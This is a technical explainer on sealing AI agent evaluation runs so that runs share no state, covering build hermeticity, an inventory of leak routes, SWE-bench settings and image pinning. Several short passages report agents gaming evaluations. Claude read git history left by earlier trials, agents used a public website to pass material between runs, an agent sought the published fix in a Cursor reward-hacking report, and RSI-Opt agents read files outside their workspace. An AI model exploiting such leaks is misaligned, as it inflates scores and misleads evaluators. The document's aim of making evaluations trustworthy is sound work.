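# Hermetic agent evaluations: giving every run the same sealed starting state

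## What it means to seal an evaluation run

An agent evaluation scores how well a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, carries out a task over many steps. Because a model's output varies between attempts, evaluators often set the same task several times and report how often the agent succeeds. Reporting this rate assumes that the attempts are separate trials from the same starting point. But attempts often share disks, stored downloads, online services or the public web, and one attempt can change what the next one finds. Sealing an evaluation means closing those connections, so that every attempt starts from an identical state, can read only what the evaluators listed beforehand, and leaves nothing behind for other attempts to read. Much of the method comes from software engineering, where programmers had a similar problem with compiling programs and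 called their solution the hermetic build.

### The parts of a run

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a small coding task as an example. The agent has to fix a login program that lets people in when the password field is empty. Two tests then check that the program rejects an empty password and a missing one, and another check confirms that the security log recorded the blocked attempt.

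A run is one attempt at this task, from the first instruction to the final score. Anthropic calls this a "trial", and some other authors call it an "episode". The harness is the software that starts the run, passes the agent's commands to its tools, records them and scores the result. The commands execute in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that holds the login program's code and whatever the agent needs to work on it. Egress is network traffic from the sandbox to anything outside it.

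Most sandboxes are either containers or virtual machines. Docker's *What is a container?* describes a container as an isolated process that comes with all the files it needs. Containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and network connections. A virtual machine has its own kernel and a whole operating system, so it uses more resources. This matters for sealing because two containers with identical files may run on different kernels, and a program inside can usually detect which one.

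The files come from an image, which is a stored filesystem. According to Docker's *What is an image?*, nobody can modify an image once it exists; one can only make a new image or add changes on top. Fifty runs of the login task can therefore start from the same read-only image while each writes its changes to a private layer, an arrangement called copy-on-write. The image is identified by its digest, a cryptographic hash of its contents, so changing even one byte changes the digest. A start manifest fixes the run's starting state by listing these digests together with settings like the memory limit.

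A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's disk, and sometimes its memory, from which the sandbox can restart. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents, the harness takes a snapshot of the model's filesystem when the work is over, stops the container, and only then starts the scoring environment. Evaluators can also take a snapshot in the middle of a run, called a checkpoint, to resume from that point.

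### Builds as functions of declared inputs

A build turns source code into a program. It needs a compiler and usually many libraries, and an ordinary build uses whichever ones are on the machine, so the same source can produce a working program on one computer and an error on another.

*Hermeticity*, a documentation page for the widely used build tool Bazel, defines a hermetic build system as one that always returns the same output for the same source code and configuration, because it isolates the build from changes to the host machine. The system achieves this isolation partly by treating tools as source code. For example, it downloads its own copy of a specific compiler instead of using the one on the machine. It also identifies inputs by hash, which distinguishes a changed input from the original. Bazel's list of common faults includes builds that write to their own source folder. The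 first build changes the folder, and a second build from the same folder may then fail. Agent runs that share a working directory have the same problem.

Nix, a package manager, takes the idea more literally. Nix's *Introduction* describes packages as the results of functions without side effects. The output of such a function depends only on its arguments, and the function changes nothing else. Here the arguments are the source code, the compiler, the libraries and the build script, and the output is the package. Nix stores the package in a directory whose name contains a hash of everything used to build it.

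*Vibenix*, by Schwaighofer, Monis and colleagues, explains that the sandbox for a Nix build contains almost nothing except the declared dependencies, and that the build has no network access unless the recipe gives the hash of each download in advance. If a recipe leaves out a library the build needs, the build stops with an error, whereas on an ordinary machine the omission could have gone unnoticed.

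Two parties can also check the result by building the program separately and comparing hashes. Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes this practice, says in its *Definitions* that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of its output. The hashes are guaranteed to match only if both parties use the described environment. The project's *What's in a build environment?* notes that a newer compiler will probably produce different bytes from the same source, and that requiring identical output in that case would be unfeasible.

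### Hermetic, reproducible, isolated

Bazel's definition runs two properties together, since it requires both isolation from the host and identical output. An early draft of SLSA, a security specification for software supply chains, kept them apart and added a third. In SLSA's *Requirements*, a build is:

- hermetic if its authors declared every step, source and dependency in advance, by references that cannot change, and the steps ran without network access;
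- isolated if no other build, earlier or simultaneous, influenced it;
- reproducible if running it again on identical inputs gives bit-for-bit identical output.

A build can have any one of these and lack the other two. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) give the best evidence that hermetic builds need not be reproducible. They rebuilt 709,816 Nix packages from snapshots of the collection between 2017 and 2023 and compared the results with the originals. More than 99% built successfully, but the share that was bit-for-bit identical ranged from 69% to 91%, and in the most recent snapshot about 9.4% still differed. Of the differing packages they analysed, 14.8% contained a build date. The clock is strictly an undeclared input, but the draft's definition covers only steps, sources, dependencies and the network.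 Malka and colleagues also found packages that had recorded the host's kernel version, which the Nix sandbox does not hide.

A package that stamps itself with the date can be hermetic without being reproducible, and it can lack isolation too. Fluid Attacks' *SLSA compliance*, a security company's account of its own practice, mentions machines on which Nix builds share a persistent store with previous builds. The package would not be isolated if it were built on one of those machines.

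A build can be isolated without being hermetic. For example, it might run in a new virtual machine and then download the latest version of a library. No other build can affect it, but its output changes whenever the library's maintainers publish an update. SLSA's *Producing artifacts*, from a later version of the specification, allows this. It requires isolation at its highest build level but leaves hermeticity for the future, on the grounds that hermeticity requires substantial changes to the build platform and to each build.

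A build can be reproducible without being sealed. If somebody compiles a short program on an office computer, in a folder open to other builds, using the compiler that came with the machine, anyone with that compiler will get the same bytes. But the build isn't sealed, because nobody declared the compiler and another build could have tampered with the folder. Matching hashes are evidence that two builds produced the same output, but only weak evidence about what either of them read.

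For an agent run, "hermetic" must also include isolation, meaning that the run depends only on inputs declared in advance and leaves nothing behind that another run can read. Current benchmarks meet this standard to different degrees. The published runs of *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) use images with every package preinstalled, mount only the files listed in a manifest as read-only, and disable networking. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software for deployment, gives each run its own containers on an internal network and destroys them afterwards, but lets the agent reach package registries through a proxy that logs the traffic. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge which software vulnerabilities are exploitable, the containers start out identical, but the agents can search the web. *VEX-Bench*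 calls its environment sealed because it contains no path to the answers, which is a narrower claim than saying that every input is declared in advance.

### Where the comparison with builds fails

A build follows a recipe that someone wrote down before it started. An agent makes up the recipe as it goes. The notation in *UniACE* (2026), a framework for running different agent benchmarks under a common harness, helps to locate the difference. Each run begins from a state $E_0$, and the agent's action $a_t$ at step $t$ changes the state according to

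$$E_{t+1} = \delta(E_t, a_t).$$

Evaluators can fix $E_0$ exactly. They can also largely fix $\delta$, the rule by which the environment responds, if everything happens inside the sandbox. A build script fixes the actions too, but in an agent run the model samples them a few characters at a time, and each sample depends on everything before it.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. They tested twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words), with ten attempts at each fault per combination. For a given combination, the share of faults solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten passes through the set. Setting the temperature to zero should in theory remove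 the randomness, but one model at that setting still solved 19.8% of the faults on its worst pass and 25.2% on its best. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to rounding in the arithmetic, parallel computation and the way a server groups requests, and note that the environment can contribute too. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different strategies.

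So evaluators can't check the seal by comparing hashes of the results, as engineers do with builds, though they can still hash the starting state. If two supposedly identical builds produce different bytes, an engineer has something to investigate. It is normal for two runs of the login task to produce different repairs, so a difference there doesn't show whether the seal held.

The agent may also act outside the sandbox by sending a message, creating an account, or asking a remote service to store a value, and deleting the container undoes none of these. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, built a small demonstration of this problem using recorded actions and no model. Run A asks a service to write a value and ends, but the write takes effect up to a quarter of a second later. Run B then starts with fresh task files but uses the same service. In 150 of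 200 pairs, which included every pair with a delay, A's late write replaced B's value and turned B's success into a failure. When each run had its own private keys in the service, this happened in none of 200 pairs. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays themselves, so the demonstration shows that this interference can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

An agent's inputs are harder to seal than those of a Nix build. A Nix recipe lists every download, so its author can give a hash for each one. But an agent with a browser chooses which pages to read during the run, so evaluators can't hash those pages in advance unless they have saved a fixed collection.

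Evaluators can promise that every run starts from the same state, receives only the inputs on a fixed list, and leaves nothing behind. They can't promise identical outcomes, and for most purposes they wouldn't want them, because how an agent's behavior varies from the same start is part of what they are measuring.

### Shared state can move a score either way

Anthropic's guide describes how leakage between runs can make scores too high or too low. Leftover files and cached data can give a later run help it should not have had. In some of the company's internal evaluations, Claude gained an advantage by reading the git history (the record of past changes to the code) from previous trials. Shared state can also make runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.

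Both are easy to produce with the login task. Suppose ten runs share a disk. If the first saves its repaired file where the others can see it, the other nine may pass by copying it. If the first fills the disk with log files instead, the other nine may fail because they cannot save their work. Either way, the ten results amount to something closer to one observation. The evaluators also cannot correct the score afterwards by subtracting a few points, because they do not know whether it is too high or too low. A comparison between two models is also distorted if one of them always runs second.

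Runs can, however, fail for the same reason without a leak between them. Anthropic gives the example of several trials that all hit the same memory limit, and says they are not independent. Casheekar and Tangirala allow separate runs to be correlated, as long as one run's effects don't carry into another. Their criterion is more useful for sealing. If every run of the login task gets too little memory because the start manifest sets the limit too low, the task is badly designed, but the runs are properly sealed from each other and better isolation wouldn't help. Isolation would fix the problem if memory ran short because another run was using it.

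Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents for ten agent evaluations. Eight stated explicitly how they reset the environment or deliberately preserved it, but only three gave explicit evidence for counting their runs separately. Readers of the other seven have to take that separation partly on trust, though the evaluations may have private safeguards. The sample was small and hand-picked, and one reviewer did the coding.

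### A leak between runs and an answer left lying about

Git history can also spoil an evaluation when no other run is involved. If the image for the login task contains the project's full history, including the later change in which the original programmers fixed the fault, even the first agent to start from that image can look up the answer. *VEX-Bench* guards against this by removing the history and giving agents only a copy of the code at the relevant point.

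The history in that image is an undeclared input, meaning something a run can read that its specification does not list. A cross-run leak is any effect of one run on the starting conditions, course or score of another. A disk filled by an earlier run is a leak even if it contains nothing worth reading. The programmers' old fix is an undeclared input but not a leak, because no other run put it there. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a case of both, in which agents in a July 2026 cyber evaluation found and used material an earlier agent had left on a public website.

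The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and the remedy for one problem can leave the other in place. Starting each run from a fresh copy of the image removes anything earlier runs wrote there, but it also gives every run the same old fix. Checking the digest won't catch this, because the digest covers the whole image, including files nobody has looked at, and will match every time. An undeclared answer also tends to raise all the scores alike, so even a careful comparison of early and late runs may not reveal it. Somebody has to inspect the image and ask what the agent could learn from it. That inspection won't detect a cache or web service that the runs will share once they have started.

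## Listing every route between runs

Evaluators can only close the connections they know about, so they first need to list everything that two runs might share. The list is easiest to build from the sandbox outwards, starting with its disk and image, then the attached caches and folders, the harness, any outside services, the network, and finally the hardware. For each item, evaluators need to know what a run can change there, how long the change lasts, and which other runs it can reach.

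The inventory should also include abandoned attempts, which have no score but may leave files behind for the runs that replace them. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested whether long professional role descriptions help a model with scientific tasks. It used a monitoring program that killed stuck jobs and restarted them. The logs show 19 restarts, and nobody kept the raw results of the interrupted attempts.

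### Simultaneous and successive leaks

A successive leak passes from an earlier run to a later one through something that outlasts the earlier run, such as a file, a database entry or a web page. A simultaneous leak passes between runs that overlap in time, and it needs no storage. For example, two containers can exchange a message over a network, or compete for memory, and leave no trace once both have stopped.

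The difference matters for scheduling. If evaluators do ten runs one after another, no two can interfere directly, but there are 45 pairs in which an earlier run could affect a later one. If they start all ten at once from fresh copies of the image, the runs have little to inherit, but each may be able to affect the other nine. Some routes, such as a shared folder, stay open under either schedule. A process that outlives its run is hard to classify, because a finished run started it but it acts during the next one. The late writes in Casheekar and Tangirala's demonstration worked this way.

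Some routes carry content, so one run can read something another run wrote, such as a repair or a hint. Others only affect how fast runs go or how often they fail, which can still change scores without revealing an answer.

The table describes each route before anyone has closed it. "Both" means the route can link simultaneous runs as well as successive ones.

| Route | What persists | Which runs it reaches | Timing | What it carries |
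|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files left on a reused disk | Installed packages, temporary files, git history | Later runs in the same sandbox | Successive | Content |
| Image contents | Everything in the image, until someone rebuilds it | Every run that starts from the image | Successive, but only if an earlier run's output gets into a rebuilt image | Content |
| Package and build caches | Downloaded packages, compiled code | Runs that use the same cache | Both | Content |
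| Harness caches of model or tool responses | Stored replies to earlier requests | Runs that send the same request | Both | Content |
| Shared volumes and scoring folders | Results, logs, submitted code | Runs and scoring programs with access to the folder | Both | Content |
| Databases and accounts behind web tasks | Orders, posts, messages, settings | Runs that use the same site or account | Both | Content |
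| Agent memory and session files | Notes, past conversations, preferences | Runs with the same memory store or configuration directory | Both | Content |
| Network between sandboxes | Nothing, unless the receiver saves it | Sandboxes on the same network | Simultaneous | Content |
| Public internet | Posts, uploads, accounts | Any run with web access | Both | Content |
| Clocks and timestamps | Dates on files and in logs | Runs that can see those dates, or whose clock another run can change | Both | Mostly disturbance, though file dates can reveal earlier activity |
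| Leftover processes and queued jobs | Running programs, scheduled tasks, unfinished requests | Later runs on the same machine or service | Successive | Content if the process can write where a later run reads, otherwise disturbance |
| Shared hardware and model servers | Usually nothing once the load drops | Runs on the same machine or server | Simultaneous | Disturbance |

The harness cache is easy to overlook because it sits outside the sandbox. If a harness stores model replies to save money, a second run that opens with the same request gets a copy of the first run's reply. Its next request is then the same too, so the cache may answer that one as well, and the harness can end up counting copies of one attempt as ten separate attempts.

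### Disks, folders and memory

Starting a new container for every run takes time, so some services reuse them. *Scientific Agents* ran its agents on Modal, a cloud service that sometimes did this. The reset between runs cleared only the working directory, so installed packages, the temporary folder and the root user's home directory carried over. Agents installed packages in 90 of the 420 runs, and a later run in the same container could have skipped installing them. More than a third of the runs hit a limit on time or on tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), so skipping an installation could have changed some scores.

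The harness didn't log which container each run used, so nobody can tell which runs were affected. The role descriptions appeared to lower the share of problems solved by 10 percentage points, but according to the paper, some of that drop may have had other causes. The containers also shared storage volumes that held other runs' results. Two agents listed directory contents, but the logs contain no sign that any agent read another run's results.

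*Firepool* (2026), LinkedIn's system for keeping machines with GPUs ready for new jobs, empties the folder of uploaded code when a job ends, but packages from that job can remain in the machine's Python installation. Firepool therefore reuses a machine only for jobs from the same owner. This separates LinkedIn's users from each other, but it wouldn't separate the runs in an evaluation, which usually all have the same owner.

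*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a system for training coding agents without containers, packs prebuilt environments into compressed archives and reuses them across runs. An archive works much like an image if no run can alter it, but if runs can write to it, content can pass between them. Even a read-only cache can link simultaneous runs, because they compete for the disk when they unpack archives. The system therefore limits how many archives are unpacked at once.

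Links to shared folders can undo the separation that a container provides. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, gives each project its own container and workspace. But it links large items, including the folder of installed JavaScript packages, from the project's main folder instead of copying them. If that folder is writable and outlives the container, any package that one run changes will still be changed in the project's next run.

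Other evaluations run the agent without a container. The results in *EvoClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents learn reusable skills, came from 32 workers running as ordinary processes on the machine, with each task in its own workspace. Ordinary processes normally share a temporary folder, a home directory and a network, so separate workspaces cover only part of the first row of the table. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) also lets agents run commands on a shared host. It keeps answers and earlier results out of the workspace, but calls this "task-level content isolation" and does not claim that it is a security boundary. It also keeps a record of every command so that others can check whether an agent looked outside its workspace.

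Agent memory needs its own check, because the software that runs the agent often stores past conversations outside the task's folder. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, gives each of its 9,600 runs a new container and a separate configuration directory so that conversations and cached context can't carry over. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) studies how agents keep notes over several sessions, so it can't simply delete them and instead gives every combination of model, random seed, condition, run and code repository its own memory store. After an adversarial audit, *DreamBench-SWE* repeated the evaluation in containers that lacked the scoring files but still had network access.

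*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from workspace agents, also closes several routes but leaves one open. Each run has its own container, session and memory, and the mail and web services in the tasks are separate or controlled. The containers can still reach the public internet, though no task tells an agent to use it.

### Differences that only look like leaks

Scores can change over time even when no run affects another. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) points out that agents, editors and their extensions update themselves, so scores may shift between a Tuesday and a Thursday even if the evaluators have changed nothing. If an update improves later runs, an evaluator might wrongly suspect that they inherited files from earlier ones.

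File paths can have a similar effect between machines. In one Microsoft evaluation of which cloud provider agents choose by default, the workspace belonged to a user named "azureuser", and the agent chose Azure. Microsoft couldn't tell whether the agent would have chosen it without that name. The inventory should list the updates and the user name because both are undeclared inputs, but separating the runs wouldn't fix either problem.

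### Load on machines and model servers

Runs usually can't read each other's content through shared hardware, but the resources available to a run can affect its score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested one Claude model on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The infrastructure error rate was 5.8% at the strictest setting, which killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting.

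When Anthropic raised the limit to three times the recommendation, errors fell to 2.1%, but success rates changed by no more than noise because most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Above that limit, success rose faster than errors fell, because agents could now try solutions that involved installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

Anthropic set these limits on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how much runs disturb each other. It does suggest that occasional competition for memory would cause crashes more often than it would change scores. The effect is probably larger if containers have no fixed limit and the machine is crowded for some runs and nearly empty for others. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because model servers slow down when they are busy, but it has not measured this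 formally.

### The Tencent audit

In September 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent Zhuque Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, looked for such routes in public evaluation software. Their paper, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 deployment cases from 15 public code repositories, covering agents that work with code, command lines, browsers, desktops, phones and business software. They traced the default settings and published launch instructions, archived 70 files and ran five local probes.

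One probe used mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source coding agent. It starts each Docker container without assigning it a network, so Docker puts them all on its default network, called the bridge. Wu and colleagues started two containers this way and ran a small web service in the first. From the second, they read three newly generated markers exactly. The second container had no copy of the markers beforehand, and the containers shared no folder and had no port open to the host. When the researchers turned off the second container's network, the read failed, but commands inside the container still worked.

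They then tried the same thing with Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers. Harbor gives each session its own project name, and Docker creates a separate network for each project. The sender could read its own marker, but the receiver's request to the sender's address timed out. So whether two containers can reach each other depends on how the harness sets up the network. Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, generates Docker settings that switch off the sandbox's network altogether. Wu and colleagues found this by reading the source code.

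Another probe concerned scoring in SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's benchmark of software tasks. The benchmark gives each attempt's result files different names, but attempts at the same task use the same workspace if they share an output folder. In the probe, one attempt overwrote another's files. This can happen after both agents have finished, so even perfectly sealed sandboxes wouldn't prevent it.

WebArena tests agents on working websites. The library BrowserGym connects agents to these sites through shared addresses and accounts. Each agent may have a separate browser session, but the site behind them has one database. The usual software for launching these runs respects dependencies between tasks and doesn't run repeated attempts in parallel, which reduces interference between simultaneous runs. But a post or changed setting left by one run could still reach a later one. Wu and colleagues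 inferred this route from the code and didn't test it.

The retail tasks in tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests, avoid the problem. The loader builds a new copy of the shop's data for each attempt, and when Wu and colleagues called it twice, they got two independent copies. This only works because the shop is simulated and its whole database is small enough to load every time.

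The probes show that information can travel along these routes, but not that agents would use them. No model took part, and the researchers gave the receiving container the sender's address. An agent would have to find that address itself and have some reason to look for it. The sample was also hand-picked, so we can't infer from it how common open routes are elsewhere. Different teams run the same benchmark tasks on different infrastructure, so a benchmark's name isn't enough to determine which routes are open. Wu and colleagues found published setups that used the cloud services Modal and Daytona, whose isolation they didn't test.

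*RSI-Opt* (2026), which studies agents that improve the training of other models, searched 528 transcripts for file paths outside the agent's workspace and flagged one of 18,895 tool calls. The agents did have places to look, because some other paths on the shared filesystem had remained visible. But two agents in a second group, whose job was to improve the first group, read example files outside their folders before the researchers restricted file access.

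These counts cover only logged calls in one project. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, by contrast, Claude read the git history that earlier runs had left, and agents have used public websites as message boards. I expect how often agents use other runs' material to depend heavily on whether it is useful and easy to find, so a low count in one evaluation is a weak reason to leave a route open in another.

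### A worked inventory: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults that Bjarnason and colleagues used, is a convenient example because several organisations publish their settings for it. Suppose evaluators run an agent on each fault ten times in Docker containers on one machine.

**Disk and image.** SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes three layers of images: a base for all tasks, about 60 environment images with different Python setups, and an instance image for each task. Each container writes its changes to a private layer, so if every run gets a new container, no run inherits files from another through the disk. Evaluators should confirm that the harness never reuses a container after an error.

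The image contents need more attention. NIST, the US standards agency, mentions a loophole in SWE-bench that involved git history, and says that published logs let outsiders assess its effect on the leaderboard afterward. Image names are also a problem, because a publisher can attach the tag "latest" to a different image at any time. The UK AI Security Institute's *SWE-bench* settings for Inspect use that tag by default, for images from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own build file for one task starts from an environment image with the same tag. Two batches of runs a month apart could therefore start from different files, and the evaluators would need to compare digests to find out.

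**Caches.** By default, the SWE-bench harness keeps the base and environment images, which takes about 100 GB. It can also keep every image, which takes about 2,000 GB. Agents can't write to these images, so keeping them opens no route between runs. Rebuilding them for every batch may be worse, because two builds could in principle differ. The environment script that Epoch AI shows, for example, specifies Python 3.6 but not an exact release.

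A cache of results is more dangerous. AISBench is another harness that runs the benchmark, and its *SWEbench User Guide* sensibly recommends a "reuse" option that skips completed tasks after a failure. But if the evaluators point the second of their ten attempts at the first attempt's folder, they may collect the first results again. Each attempt needs its own output folder, which also guards against the overwriting that Wu and colleagues found in SWE-bench Pro.

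**Accounts and agent memory.** The tasks involve no shared web accounts, so that row is empty. The memory row depends on the agent software, not the benchmark. If the agent runs on the host and keeps its session files in the user's home directory, all 5,000 runs may share them, even though each has a new container. A separate configuration directory, as in *ParanoiaEval*, would prevent this.

**Network.** Whether runs of the same benchmark have network access can depend on the harness. The UK AI Security Institute's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists internet access as off by default. Under mini-SWE-agent's default Docker settings, containers share Docker's bridge network, through which they can normally reach each other and the internet. An example in NVIDIA's NeMo Gym documentation runs a version of mini-SWE-agent with Docker. It includes settings that turn off the network, make the filesystem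 read-only and limit the number of processes, but all three are commented out, so the user has to enable them. Evaluators can check their own setup with "docker network inspect bridge", which lists the containers on that network and which the SWE-bench guide suggests for network trouble.

**Clocks and leftover processes.** Containers use the host's clock, so the date differs between batches. Stopping a container also stops the programs inside it, but something has to stop the container. NVIDIA's example keeps each container running with a command that sleeps for about 68 years and then repeats. If the harness crashes before cleaning up, the container and anything the agent started in it may keep running beside later runs. Documentation often gives little detail about these routes. Casheekar and Tangirala found evaluations that let agents start background processes but didn't state what happened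 to those processes at the end.

**Hardware.** The SWE-bench guide advises using fewer workers than three quarters of the processor cores, and never 24 or more, because too many will slow each other down. It suggests 12 on a 16-core machine. Memory seems to matter less on SWE-bench than on Terminal-Bench. When Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, raising memory to five times the usual amount increased the score by only 1.54 percentage points. That is still enough to reorder two closely matched models, so evaluators should give both the same resource limits and number of workers.

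## Building an identical starting image

Evaluators can finish the image before any run begins, so they control it more fully than anything else in the inventory. They need every run to start from the same bytes, and they need to know what the image contains. They can build the image once, store it, and start every run from the stored copy, or they can keep only the recipe, usually a text file called a Dockerfile, and rebuild the image whenever a machine needs it. The first method gives every run the same bytes, but a rebuilt image usually differs from the original.

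### Why a rebuilt image differs

A Dockerfile lists the steps for building an image, such as starting from a base image, installing packages and copying in files. Many of these steps download something, and what they download depends on the build date. For example, SWE-bench's recipe for one Django task accepts version 3.3.2 or later of the asgiref library. Epoch AI published prebuilt SWE-bench images partly for this reason. It also warned that a build fails if a dependency disappears or moves.

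Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tested how often two builds match when little time passes between them. Solarin tried to build an image from each of 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile and succeeded for 1,123 (56%). Solarin then built each of these images twice from scratch with the same tools and compared the digests. Only 30 pairs (2.7%) matched. Another 209 (18.6%) matched once Solarin set the timestamps to a fixed date, and the other 884 (78.7%) still differed. Besides file dates and ordering, the most common differences were in system logs, caches and compiled files.

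An agent would hardly notice some of these differences, such as a different date in a log. A different library version is more serious, because it can determine whether a repair works. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) measured both kinds of change over a longer period. They took 5,298 image builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and repeated them less than two years later.

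| Comparison with the 2023 build | Result |
|---|---|
| Still builds | 3,836 of 5,298 (72%) |
| Same image hash | None |
| Same contents in every file | 4 of about 1,100 pairs |
| Same version of every package | 70 of 1,096 pairs |
| Same major version of every package | 406 of 1,096 pairs |
| Same packages, in any version | 573 of 1,096 pairs |

The smaller totals in the table count only the pairs for which the researchers could still get the original image. In half of the pairs they could compare by package, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Judging by this sample, if evaluators had tested one model in 2023 and another two years later, building the sandbox from the same Dockerfile each time, the two models would have worked with different software in about 94% of cases.

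So evaluators should store the image. They still need a good recipe, because they will have to build a new image if they find a fault in the old one, and because the recipe is the easiest way for others to see what the image contains.

### Pinning the inputs

Pinning an input means giving it a name that always refers to the same thing. The base image is the first input to pin, because everything else is built on it. Most Dockerfiles name it by a movable tag, such as "python:3.11". In *PROBE*, a benchmark of whether agents can find bugs across a whole codebase, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) used a loose tag for Node, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. When a rebuild picked up a newer release with different Unicode tables, 32 tests of the PDF viewer pdf.js stopped working. Their recipes now name an exact release, such as 20.18.1. A digest is stricter, because a publisher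 can rebuild an image and keep the same release number.

One tag can also refer to several images. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) resolved about 6.4 million tags on Docker's public registry into 7.4 million digests, because a tag may cover a separate image for each type of processor. Evaluators who use both Intel and ARM machines can therefore start different images from the same tag, so they should record the digest of the image each machine loads.

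Code from git also needs an identifier that can't be reassigned. Programmers usually mark a release with a git tag and expect the tag not to change, but git lets them move or delete it. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) compared successive archived copies of public repositories and found 10.2 million altered tags. Most had been deleted, but about 626,000 had been moved, 68% of them to different source code. Only 0.41% of the repositories with tags were affected, so the risk for any one dependency is small, but a benchmark may have thousands of dependencies. A commit hash avoids the problem because it is computed from the code, so it always refers to the same code.

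The next step is to pin the library versions. A lockfile lists the exact version of every library a project needs, including indirect dependencies, and usually a hash of each file. The package manager must also run in a mode that prevents changes to the lockfile. Paina and colleagues' instructions for building images require this mode for each JavaScript package manager they use. If a project has no lockfile, the instructions are to stop and ask a person, because a fresh installation would bring in versions from after the benchmark's date. Having to edit the lockfile to make the build work also calls for investigation.

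System packages, such as compilers and command-line tools, rarely come with a lockfile. The usual remedy is to install them from a dated archive. Debian, the Linux distribution behind many base images, keeps public copies of its package repository from past dates, so a recipe that names one date gets the same packages every time. Many recipes don't name a date. SWE-bench's images for the plotting library matplotlib, for instance, upgrade every system package to the newest version available on the day of the build.

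The package archive's date should match the task as well as stay fixed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a SWE-bench Multilingual task about a 2019 bug in jq, a small program for processing data. The image was built after the bug was fixed and included a recent copy of jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with that copy, failed, concluded that the problem had already been solved, and went looking for the published solution. The copy was an undeclared input present in every run, not a leak between runs, and a package archive from 2019 would have kept it out.

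Old packages have known security holes, and the literature that Malka and colleagues reviewed gives conflicting advice about whether pinning is worth missing the updates. Pinning is usually the better choice for a sandbox, because the holes matter mostly if an agent can use one to take control of the host, and evaluators can update the host and its kernel without changing the image.

For the login task, the pinned part of a Dockerfile might look like this, with invented digests:

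```dockerfile
FROM python:3.11-slim@sha256:7c1e…
COPY requirements.lock /tmp/
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir --require-hashes -r /tmp/requirements.lock
COPY login/ /work/
```

The third line makes the installer reject any library whose hash isn't in the lockfile.

Ordinary pinning helps less than one might expect. Malka and colleagues found a statistically significant relationship between following the standard Dockerfile advice and how many packages changed version in a rebuild, but it accounted for only about 12% of the variation. But the rules they tested require tags and version numbers, and a publisher can change what those refer to. A Dockerfile can also follow the rule for Python packages and leave its system packages unpinned. The result is therefore a reason to pin everything by hash and still store the image.

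### Cleaning, checking and storing

Builds leave behind files such as downloaded installers, package lists, logs and caches. Solarin's template for cleaner Dockerfiles deletes them and empties the file that holds the machine's unique identifier. The deletion has to happen in the same step as the installation, because Docker saves each step as a separate layer and a file deleted in a later step still takes up space in the earlier one. The template identifies its base image by tag, so anyone who copies it should also add a digest.

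Cleaning the image makes rebuilds more alike and removes material that an agent might read. For example, a package cache could hold a newer release of the library the agent has to repair. Repository history is the most serious case, and is discussed below in relation to SWE-bench.

Before storing the image, evaluators should check that it works. Paina and colleagues run the project's own tests inside it until none fail, then record the test totals in the Dockerfile. Anyone who rebuilds the image later can compare their totals with the recorded ones. This comparison would have revealed the 32 broken tests, though it can't prove that two images are identical.

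Then the evaluators store the image and start every run from its digest. The main drawback is the disk space required. The full set of SWE-bench images needs far less than the documented 2,000 GB, because many of them share layers and Docker stores a shared layer only once. When Epoch AI counted each layer once, the total was 684 GiB, and rearranging the layers reduced it to 67 GiB. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) describes shrinking the 500 Verified images from 240 GiB to 31 GiB, or to 5 GiB as a single compressed file. According to the UK AI Security Institute, building the Verified images with its software on first use can take several hours and about 280 GB.

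Evaluators should keep their own copy of the starting image. Malka and colleagues knew where 3,620 of their images from 2023 had been published, but 2,079 of these were no longer available. A digest still identifies an image after the registry has deleted it, but it can't be used to recover the image.

### The start manifest

The image digest covers the files, but a run's starting state also depends on settings outside the image. The start manifest puts everything in one place. A small one for the login task could look like this, again with invented and shortened digests:

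```json
{
  "agent_software": "sha256:b82d…",
  "cpus": 2,
  "image": "sha256:41c9…",
  "kernel": "6.8.0-52",
  "memory_gib": 4,
  "network": "none",
  "platform": "linux/amd64",
  "prompt": "sha256:0e6a…",
  "start_script": "sha256:d57f…",
  "user": "agent"
}
```

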